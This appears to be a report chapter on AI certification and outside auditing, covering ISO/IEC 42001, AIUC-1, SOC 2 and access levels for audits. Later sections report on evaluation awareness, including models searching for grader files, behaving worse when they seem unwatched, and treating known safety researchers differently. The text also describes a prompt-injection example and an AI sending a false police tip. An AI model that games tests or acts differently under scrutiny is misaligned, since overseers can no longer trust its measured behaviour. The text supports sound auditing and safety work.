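AstraZeneca's auditors assessed the company against its own principles and reported to its managers, so a hospital could not have used the result to compare AstraZeneca with another firm. Certification is more standardised. An outside body examines a company against a published standard and, if the company meets it, issues a certificate that the company can show to anyone. The certificate's value depends on what the standard covers and whether the certifier would refuse a company that did not meet it.

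### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The best-known standard of this kind for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which a company decides how to develop or use AI and checks that its staff follow those decisions.

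To meet the standard, the vendor of the ranking tool would need an AI policy that senior managers support, and named people responsible for carrying it out. It would have to assess the risks its AI poses and, separately, the AI's effects on individuals and society, such as unfair rejections of applicants. It would also need to train its staff, keep records, audit itself, have managers review the results, and correct any problems. The standard also has 38 specific controls under nine objectives, according to *Final audit evidence collection for ISO 42001 AIMS* by Elevate Consult, which sells help with preparing for audits. These controls cover matters such as data quality, suppliers and information for users. The vendor can leave some out, but it has to justify each omission in a document called the statement of applicability, so the hospital has good reason to request that document.

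### From document review to surveillance visits

Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes an audit in two stages, with visits every year afterwards. For the vendor, it might go as follows:

1. The vendor lists its AI systems and compares its current practices with the standard, which is known as a gap analysis. Certifiers such as BSI sell training and pre-certification assessments to companies at this point.
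2. In stage 1, the certifier's auditors review the documents and the design of the management system. They might ask for the impact assessment and the written procedure for testing bias.
3. In stage 2, they check whether the system works in practice. They might pick three recent releases, ask for the bias test that the procedure requires for each, and interview the engineer who approved it.
4. If the vendor passes both stages, the certifier issues a certificate that lasts three years. The auditors return each year for a surveillance audit, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the vendor has stopped following its procedures.

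A vendor that updates its tool every month will release 36 versions over the certificate's three years. The auditors will visit about three times, and they will mostly read records of how the vendor tested the tool.

### Why a certificate does not say that a model is fair

Suppose the stage 2 auditors open one of those records and find that the tool selects one group at 0.6 times the rate of another. The vendor ran the test its procedure required, recorded the result, and had a manager accept the risk on the grounds that the tool is equally reliable for both groups. This could well satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard lets a company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The auditors could object if the vendor had broken its own rule or failed to consider applicants at all, but they have no threshold of their own to apply.

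The hospital still learns something from the certificate, since a vendor with nobody responsible for bias, or with no records of its tests, should fail the audit. But it learns only that the vendor has a way of noticing problems and deciding what to do about them. The hospital would have to ask separately what the vendor decided.

A certificate also covers only the activities named in its scope. Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which reads documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. If the vendor had built its ranking tool on Bedrock, that certificate would cover Amazon's management of Bedrock but not what the vendor did with it. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, mentions its ISO 42001 certification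 in a press release without giving the scope.

Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and its model sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police 18 months later. This does not show that the certifier made a mistake, because management systems exist partly to find and correct failures, and Anthropic did eventually find this one. But the certificate did not guarantee how the company's models would behave.

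### Certification schemes that test the product

Some schemes examine the AI system itself. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes one that Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed with CertX, a Swiss company that sells certification. They derived 139 objectives from 38 laws, standards and guidance documents, with 260 "means of compliance", or ways of showing that a system meets an objective. Some of these concern procedures or documents. Others are technical tests, for which the researchers identified 95 methods.

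The company applying for a certificate first rates how risky its system is, and the certifier checks the rating. The tests of reliability then use three kinds of input. For a system that classifies photographs of skin lesions, which was one of the project's two trial cases, these might be:

- ordinary photographs with small flaws, such as slight blur;
- photographs with larger disturbances, including ones that somebody has altered to fool the model;
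- pictures that the system was never meant to handle, such as a photograph of a tattoo.

The researchers also built software that repeats the tests whenever the developer changes the model's code or data. This handles monthly updates much better than an annual visit does, provided that the certifier sees the results.

The scheme still leaves the company some discretion. One objective requires it to define its own performance metrics, state what performance it expects and justify the choice. The scheme also had no fairness objectives when the paper appeared, though Forster and colleagues planned to add them later. The vendor of the ranking tool could therefore have worked through 62 objectives on human oversight without the certifier checking selection rates. The researchers also expect chatbots to need new requirements and methods, because the answers of large language models depend on context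 and are hard to score.

The software in Singapore's AI Verify does measure fairness, along with robustness and explainability, in conventional models that classify or predict from tables and images. The government launched the toolkit in 2022 with a checklist of processes, based on 11 principles. A separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, tests language models. AI Verify has no pass mark, and the Singaporean authorities warn that a tested system may still be biased or unsafe. The company normally runs the toolkit itself, so this is a first-party check. But because the method is public, the hospital can ask two competing vendors to run the same test on the same applicants and compare the reports.

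### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

The newest scheme combines an examination of the company with tests of its product. In a SOC 2 examination, licensed accountants assess a company's controls over its information systems against criteria from their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Customers of software companies routinely ask for a SOC 2 report. In October, the AICPA opened a public consultation on changes to the criteria, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026).

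AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. In the same month as the consultation, the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would offer the two together. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they call this the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

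Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. Schellman sells these audits and was the first firm authorised to do them. The company seeking certification first chooses which agent to submit. AIUC then looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards, and works with it to close them. Next, AIUC attacks the agent with realistic scenarios. If the medicines chatbot could look things up on the web, AIUC might use a technique called prompt injection, hiding text in a web page that tells the chatbot to recommend a double dose. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence and judges whether the agent meets the standard. Fieldguide, which has been through the process, says that it involves thousands of scenarios and that AIUC repeats the testing at least once a quarter.

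Other holders include the coding tool Cursor, the legal AI company Harvey, and KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, which had its own agent certified.

Quarterly testing would probably catch a faulty update months before an annual audit did. But cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data the assessment covers. Documents alone may be enough to meet some requirements on safety and harm to society.

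### From the company to the accreditation body

The hospital cannot watch the certifier at work, so it needs some other reason to trust the certifier. For ISO/IEC 42001, that reason is accreditation, which means another body attests that the certifier is competent and impartial. In the United States, that body is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). According to Sensiba, an audit firm that ANAB accredited in May 2025, ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024. Certifiers can also operate without accreditation, so the hospital should check whether the certificate names an accreditation body.

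Accreditation bodies can now assess these certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which sets requirements for choosing audit teams, carrying out initial and surveillance audits, and suspending or withdrawing certificates. It also gives rules for calculating how long an audit should take, which matters because the easiest way for a certifier to undercut its competitors is to spend fewer days on each audit. ANAB accredited its first certifier before this standard existed, so the earliest certificates came from firms that had not had to meet it.

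Accreditation bodies largely check each other through peer assessments, so the chain of oversight ends with them. They have reputations to protect in many other industries, which makes this less circular than it sounds, but none of them needs to have tested an AI model.

The table compares the three schemes.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's management of AI | Controls over information systems | A particular AI agent |
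| Author of the criteria | ISO and IEC | AICPA | AIUC |
| Assessor | A certification body | A licensed accounting firm | AIUC runs the tests; an audit firm examines the evidence |
| Who checks the assessor | An accreditation body | Other accountants, through peer review | AIUC |

AIUC-1 has the shortest chain of accreditation, because AIUC accredits the auditors itself. Zeltser concludes that the standard rests on AIUC's own authority. The partnership with the AICPA may add to that authority, although the AICPA now has a stake in AIUC-1's success.

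A longer chain can also fail, as a dispute over SOC 2 suggests. In 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates the paperwork for SOC 2 examinations, of inventing evidence for its customers and sending those customers to audit firms that approved whatever they received. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports the accusation and Delve's denial. Delve says independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and what its accusers call pre-filled evidence was standard templates. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a group of anonymous former customers examined 494 SOC 2 reports and alleged that 493 were nearly identical.

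Some repetition between reports is normal, because auditors use stock wording to describe their methods. Identical controls and test results across hundreds of different companies would be much harder to explain. No outsider has established which kind of repetition the reports contain. But if the allegations are true, licensing and peer review did not stop the practice, and it came to light through a leaked spreadsheet.

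Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, had already warned in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility* that speed "may come at the expense of quality and objectivity". The accountants in the article like the new software but say that its marketing pressures firms to cut corners. The AICPA has since tightened its checks. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that from June its staff would identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early.

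### When the auditee pays

In all three schemes, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. This can favor lenient auditors even if they are honest. If two firms are equally competent but one is slightly more willing to accept an explanation, companies with something to explain will tend to hire that one, and the stricter firm will lose business. The hospital would prefer the stricter firm, but it doesn't choose the auditor.

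The company can also influence the result before the audit starts by narrowing its scope. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article, Desai (2026) warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broad endorsement. Desai also complains that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside assessments without defining who is qualified to do them. Schellman, which Desai runs, would gain from stricter rules on who may audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit that does not sell audits, has a similar worry about scope. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) argues that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

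Independence is also in doubt when auditors assess something they helped to create. If a firm designs a vendor's bias test and later audits it, finding a flaw means criticising its own work. DNV says in *The 8 steps to certification* that, as a third-party certifier, it cannot help customers put a management system in place. Accountants doing assurance work must similarly be independent "in both fact and appearance", according to a letter to California's privacy regulator, the CPPA. In practice, the separation between helping clients and auditing them is less clear. DNV sells training, BSI sells a rehearsal of the audit, and PwC UK (2025) launched an assurance service for AI alongside its existing advice on managing AI risks, though it describes the two as distinct.

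AIUC combines more roles than any of these firms. It wrote the standard, helps companies meet it, tests the result, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Schellman examines the evidence and says it acts only as an assessor, but AIUC runs the technical tests. AIUC's founders argue that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage.

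This is a reasonable answer for some kinds of harm. If the medicines chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the patient sues, AIUC may have to pay. But job applicants whom an AI agent rejects unfairly will rarely find out, let alone sue, so their losses usually cost the insurer nothing. The incentive is also missing when a company buys the certificate but not the insurance.

### Enron, Wirecard and the 737 MAX

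Writers on AI auditing often turn to other industries for evidence of what happens when auditors depend on the companies they audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues discuss three well-known failures. Their co-authors include employees of AIUC and UL Solutions, which both sell assessments, and people from several non-profit evaluators.

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking arrangements it had helped design, and a strict audit would have risked more than half of its income from Enron.

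Wirecard, a German payments company, failed in 2020 when €1.9 billion it claimed to hold turned out to be missing. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues cite both cases as examples of how pressure to keep large clients distorts an auditor's judgement. They also observe that audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. AI certifiers will probably do no better, since they too rely heavily on documents the company supplies. If the vendor invented the results of its bias tests, a stage 2 auditor might well accept them.

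The Boeing 737 MAX was a different kind of failure. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who did the checking on the regulator's behalf perceived undue pressure from managers, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Congress limited this delegation in 2020. The case is more relevant to internal checks than to hired auditors, but accreditation bodies face a similar risk, since a supervisor that lacks technical expertise comes to depend on the judgement of the people it supervises.

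All three companies operated under binding rules, and regulators could punish them. This makes the comparison worse for voluntary AI certification, though AI companies have less to gain from deceiving a certifier if few customers take certificates seriously.

### Remedies and what they cost

The cheapest remedy is for auditors to publish who paid them, what else they sell to the client and whether their staff own shares in it. AEF-1, a standard for evaluators of leading AI models, already requires them to disclose potential conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. But disclosure leaves the conflict in place and relies on the hospital to judge how serious it is.

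Stricter rules limit the ties between auditors and their clients. Financial auditors cannot sell certain other services to the companies they audit, and some must wait through a cooling-off period before taking a job with a client. Other rules treat an auditor's independence as threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. This limit would be hard to apply to auditors of the leading AI labs, because there are so few labs. A firm whose only clients were five labs would get at least 20% of its fees from one of them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher for this industry, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of work.

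Cooling-off periods also shrink an already small pool of experts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI, and many of the best-qualified candidates own shares in AI companies or recently worked for one. They propose that such people should not lead audits but could do narrow technical tasks if they disclose their interests. They also suggest training academics as auditors and creating graded qualifications. These measures will take time, and a sudden rise in demand before they take effect could produce more bad audits.

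A more thorough remedy is to stop the auditee from paying the auditor directly. Insurers could pay instead, or a regulator could pay from a common fund, or the industry could pay through a levy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they do not recommend any one model. Some of the authors work for AIUC, which is a reason for some caution about the case for insurers.

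The best evidence for changing who pays comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much the method of payment contributed. Emissions are also easier to recheck than the fairness of a ranking tool.

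Customers could pay too. If 50 hospitals split the cost of auditing the ranking tool equally, each would pay 2%, and the auditor would have to please the hospitals. Getting them to pay would be difficult, because a hospital that contributes nothing can still read the published report. The vendor would also have to let the auditor in, and it is more likely to do that for 50 customers than for one.

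Finally, another body could audit the auditors. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Among other methods, it would have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would expose a lenient firm more reliably than reading its files. Such a body would need legislation, and salaries high enough to compete with the industry's. It could also fall under the influence of the firms it supervises, so Brundage and colleagues suggest giving outsiders a large share of the seats on its board. It would not prevent all poor auditing, since the accounting board's inspections have repeatedly found auditors who follow checklists mechanically and pay too little attention to detail.

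Almost all of these remedies make audits more expensive, which burdens small companies most. AstraZeneca's audit took about 2,000 hours, or about 0.002% of the company's working time for a year. For a vendor with 20 employees who each work 1,700 hours a year, the same audit would take nearly 6%. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that some start-ups might give up on launching a product if they had to undergo even a basic audit. Desai also wants requirements to match the risk, so that smaller developers can afford to take part. For the ranking tool, that might mean skipping a full management system audit and paying an independent statistician for a few days to recalculate the selection rates.

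## Testing the system from outside: access, bias audits and models that notice tests

A statistician can recalculate the ranking tool's selection rates from the hospital's own hiring records, without the vendor's help. Answering most other questions requires access to the tool itself, and vendors differ in how much access they allow.

### What each level of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. For each level, the table gives a question that a tester at the level below could not answer. A tester without even black-box access has only the vendor's documents.

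| Access | What the tester gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for any input the tester chooses | Does an applicant's rank change when only the name changes? |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close did the medicines chatbot come to writing "100 mg" instead of "10 mg"? |
| White-box | Everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and the freedom to retrain it | Would a little extra training bring back dangerous advice that the vendor taught the chatbot to withhold? |

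A chatbot that always writes the most likely next word will answer "10 mg" whether the probability of "100 mg" was 0.1% or 49%. A black-box tester sees the same safe answer either way, even though at 49% a slightly different question might produce an overdose. A grey-box tester can see these probabilities but cannot retrain the model to find out what else it might do. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. This matters if the model leaks or the vendor lets customers adapt it.

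They treat access to training data, source code, development records and internal test results as a separate category, which they call "outside-the-box" access. An auditor with all of the ranking tool's weights might never discover that the vendor trained it on managers' ratings, but would see this immediately in the training data.

### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because nobody can try every input. Random sampling can set an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use, but will probably miss a fault that only a peculiar phrase triggers. A white-box tester can search for such phrases using the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes inside the model would affect its output. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way on an open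 model, then found that they also worked on those two closed models.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot tells conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. With black-box access, the tester can only compare examples of the chatbot's answers. White-box access might also show that the model's internal activity does not distinguish the two kinds of user, which would be stronger evidence that it treats them alike.

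The tester can also examine the parts of a system separately. If the medicines chatbot refuses to give a dangerous dose, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. A hospital that connects to the model directly would lose the filter.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box access, arguing that auditors should have at least this much because it provides concrete evidence about how the system behaves, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This paper and the one by Casper and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that some questions need more access. Black-box access is enough to check a claim about selection rates, which are outputs, but it gives much weaker support for a claim that a chatbot has no hidden dangerous abilities. White-box methods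 have limits too, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that tools for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from better access.

Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets, or the model itself, which criminals could then misuse. Google also told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and propose three kinds of safeguard against leaks:

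- Technical: auditors run their analyses on the company's servers through an interface that does not let them copy the weights. They might first develop the tests on a mock model.
- Physical: auditors work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.
- Legal: auditors accept confidentiality clauses and rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

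The technical option is harder than it sounds, because some combinations of answers would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and somebody would have to settle disputes over which requests are safe. But the risk of exposing the weights should be compared with the risks companies already accept. Their employees know the same secrets, and competitors regularly try to recruit them.

These safeguards deal only with leaks. A company may also refuse access because auditors could find something embarrassing or expose it to lawsuits, and a secure room does not reduce those risks.

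### Two audits of hiring tools

Two companies that sold hiring software commissioned outside audits in 2020, when such audits were still rare. They gave their auditors very different access.

pymetrics offered a screening service based on 12 computer games. An employer's best performers in a role played the games, and a model then looked for applicants who played in a similar way. The company said every model it released met the four-fifths rule. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), describe how a team from Northeastern University checked this. The team asked whether:

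- the code calculated the four-fifths ratio correctly;
- the models used sex or ethnicity as an input;
- a client could get a biased model past the check by supplying corrupted data;
- the company had safeguards against errors or misconduct by its own staff;
- its way of filling in missing data could distort the check.

pymetrics gave the team source code, files from seven completed client projects and the full data for one of them, all on a virtual machine that the company provided. The auditors did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned. The company paid through a grant to the university before it saw the findings, and the auditors could publish unfavourable results after giving it 30 days to fix any problems. They also put the contract and budget online.

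pymetrics passed. The auditors manipulated the data that a client would supply, but could not produce a biased model without the code flagging it. They did find that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the check and releasing a model anyway. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second data scientist's review, which the auditors considered reasonable. Some ethnic groups had more missing data than others, but filling the gaps by other methods did not change whether the model they tested met the rule at the pass marks pymetrics used.

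The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of sex and ethnicity, so the audit could miss large disparities. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and a tool selects 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 black men and 60 black women. Men and women have equal selection rates, and so do black and white applicants, but white women are only two-thirds as likely to be selected as white men. The auditors also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, and a tool that selected applicants at random would also meet the four-fifths rule.

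Four of the paper's eight authors worked at pymetrics, although the paper states that they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. One of the four, Frida Polli, told TechTarget that a model above the four-fifths threshold was "basically free of bias", a much broader claim than the one the auditors checked.

HireVue sold assessments that scored applicants on recorded interview answers and games. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), which examined one use of the product, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) describes the work as "an extended conversation". The auditors read HireVue's documents, asked staff and outside groups how the assessments could fail, and agreed on a list of fixes. They did not independently analyse HireVue's data or test its models, according to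 Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*.

The conversation did uncover a problem with how HireVue handled videos that contained too little to score. It set aside about 5% of videos for human reviewers for this reason, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers were a key reason, and minority candidates gave more of them. HireVue began scoring these answers automatically, which closed the gap in how often it set videos aside. ORCAA does not report whether those candidates then received lower scores.

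ORCAA concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It added that the audit was not comprehensive and that the use it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It had also accepted the company's word on whether the fixes were in place. In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the conclusion, left out these limits and called the same use "representative". Brookings says that HireVue misrepresented the audit, and criticises it for putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a challenging case, so HireVue probably didn't choose an easy one to get a good result. But ORCAA made the audit easier to misread by writing a conclusion that sounds much broader than its evidence.

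The Northeastern team had read and run pymetrics' code, so it could say that the software did what the company promised. ORCAA could conclude only that HireVue's procedures would meet the legal standard if the company followed them as documented. Neither could vouch for the versions that the companies customised for particular clients. HireVue later commissioned bias audits that began in January 2023 under New York City's proposed rules and did cover combinations of race and gender.

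### Publishing the best of many scores

Even a tester with good access can produce a true but misleading result. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. Users enter a question and choose the better of two answers from unnamed models, and the site converts the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

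Scores depend partly on luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputes the size of the effect. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores do not differ meaningfully. This is correct, but it also means that publishing only the higher score is misleading. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest larger gains, but they assume a spread in quality between versions that LMArena calls arbitrary.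 If the versions do differ in quality, a company can legitimately choose the best one, provided it then releases that version.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena still lets companies test several private versions, but it marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

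### Leaked questions, convenient explanations and changed models

A model may also do well because it was trained on the test questions. If a chatbot can answer 60% of new questions correctly but has memorised the answers to 40% of the test's questions from its training data, it will score 76%. Singh and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem by varying the share of models' training data that came from the Arena. When that share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, went from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about the live site. The result is still a good reason for the hospital to write its own questions and keep them private.

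Casper and colleagues warn that companies can use methods for explaining black-box models for fairwashing, which means choosing an explanation that makes an unfair model look fair. Suppose the ranking tool rejects people with long gaps in employment. The rule "reject anyone with a gap of more than a year" might match 95% of its decisions, and "reject anyone with less than five years' experience" might match 90%, because many of the same people fit both. The vendor could publish only the second rule and truthfully report the 90% match. A tester could expose this by submitting applicants with at least five years' experience and a gap of more than a year, for whom the two rules give opposite answers. Asking a language model to explain itself does not solve the problem, because the reasons it gives often do not match how it reached its answer.

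Finally, the vendor may change the model after the test. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the Arena's leaderboard was the one the public could use. The Arena now requires written confirmation for models it lists before release, and it removes a model if the released version differs. The hospital could keep 200 invented applications and submit them to the ranking tool every month. If the tool normally gives the same application the same score, a changed score would reveal an update, though unchanged scores would not rule one out. Cryptographic proofs of which model a company is running may eventually provide stronger evidence.

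### Evaluation awareness

Polli compared testing an algorithm for bias to testing a car's emissions. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested and reduced pollution only then. Engineers designed the software to do this, but AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, an ability called evaluation awareness.

Suppose the medicines chatbot recognises 80% of test questions as tests and answers those perfectly, but gives dangerous answers to 1% of all other questions. Its failure rate in the test will be 0.2%, a fifth of the rate in real use. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the 0.2% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 1%.

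Researchers have good evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test more than 80% of the time in some tests designed to tempt it into misbehaving. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, the model was more likely to behave badly. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes the same pattern, with covert harmful behaviour increasing when awareness was removed and decreasing when it was added. Models also searched for files with names like "grader.py", which might reveal how the test would score them.

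Noticing a test can make a model look worse as well as better. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, note that models may comply with harmful requests more readily if there seem to be no real consequences. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Google's Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell to nearly zero when the settings were more realistic and the agents were prompted less to misbehave. An artificial test can therefore overstate a danger as well as hide it. Mistaking reality for a test is also dangerous, as when Claude models broke into real systems after their instructions had described a simulation.

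*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures models' awareness of being tested in two ways. Researchers search a model's reasoning and answers for mentions of a test, or ask it directly whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) takes the second approach with 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. Asking directly shows whether a model can tell the difference, but not whether it was using that knowledge during a test. Searching the text misses awareness that the model never puts into words. Detecting that generally requires access to the model's internal activity, which gives outside testers another reason to ask for more than black-box access.

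Models may get better at noticing tests as they improve. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that awareness of being tested rose with model size across 15 models, although the pattern may be less regular within a single model family. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* partly blames AI companies for training their models on evaluations, which teaches the models what tests look like.

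### When the model recognises the tester

Models can also respond to who seems to be asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, which Transluce published in August 2026, gave Claude models 280 user identities in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers;
- invented people with the same employers;
- celebrities from outside AI;
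- invented members of the American public.

The model was given each user's email address, name and occupation, much as it would be in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It then received about 100 questions in each of four tasks: rating how likely it was to stick to its choice in an ethical dilemma, estimating its chance of solving a hard problem, grading an answer, and responding to a request that might be harmful. The questions were unrelated to the user and the same for everyone, so the researchers could attribute consistent differences to the user's identity.

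The effects were small on average. With well-known people in AI rather than members of the public, the model was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would stick to its choice and 1.5 points less confident that it would solve the problem. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale, but it refused borderline requests about equally often for both groups.

Some individuals produced much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its choices fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. The model was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Askell, and 14 points more likely when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment. In a smaller comparison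 of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

An auditor who read the models' reasoning would rarely have noticed this. In the main experiment, the user's identity came up in the reasoning in 0.84% of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%. The user's identity came up much more often with some older models, including GLM-4.6 (64%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (30%), than with the latest Claude and GPT models (less than 3%). Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

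Zhong and colleagues call this decline surprising, and its cause is uncertain. Switching off reasoning barely changed the effect, and Askell's identity still lowered the model's confidence by about 5 points. The identity therefore seems to affect the answer without passing through the written reasoning, so there may be nothing for the model to mention. The results differed when the researchers told the model that an otherwise unknown user tested AI for misbehaviour. For some of these users, the model discussed the possibility of a test in 48% of responses, and switching off reasoning reduced the effect much more.

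This still does not explain why older models mentioned the user so often. Newer models may have learned in training to leave such thoughts out. Outsiders may also see less of the reasoning than they used to, since the researchers could read only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning.

The study mostly measured models' descriptions of themselves and their answers to fixed questions, not their performance in critical work. A shift of one or two points would rarely change an audit's result, but outside testers often resemble the people who produced the larger shifts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GLM-5.2, the second-largest effect came from an invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Testers should probably repeat part of their work from an ordinary account and compare the results.

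### Would sampling real use help?

OpenAI makes its tests resemble real use by taking past conversations with users, removing identifying details, and having a new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4, this method correctly predicted whether kinds of bad behaviour would become more or less common after release 92% of the time, counting only those whose frequency changed by at least half. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult questions were right 54% of the time, little better than guessing. According to OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, models do not seem able to tell the replayed conversations from real ones. A company can cover more situations by replaying more conversations, without having to think of every possible failure in advance.

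This kind of replay has limits. Past conversations show what people asked an older model, and they may ask a more capable one for different things. Rare disasters are unlikely to appear in a sample, so testers would still need to attack the system deliberately. Removing names and email addresses protects users, but it removes the details that changed the models' behaviour in Transluce's study. A replay could therefore look completely realistic to the model and still not show how it treats a particular person.

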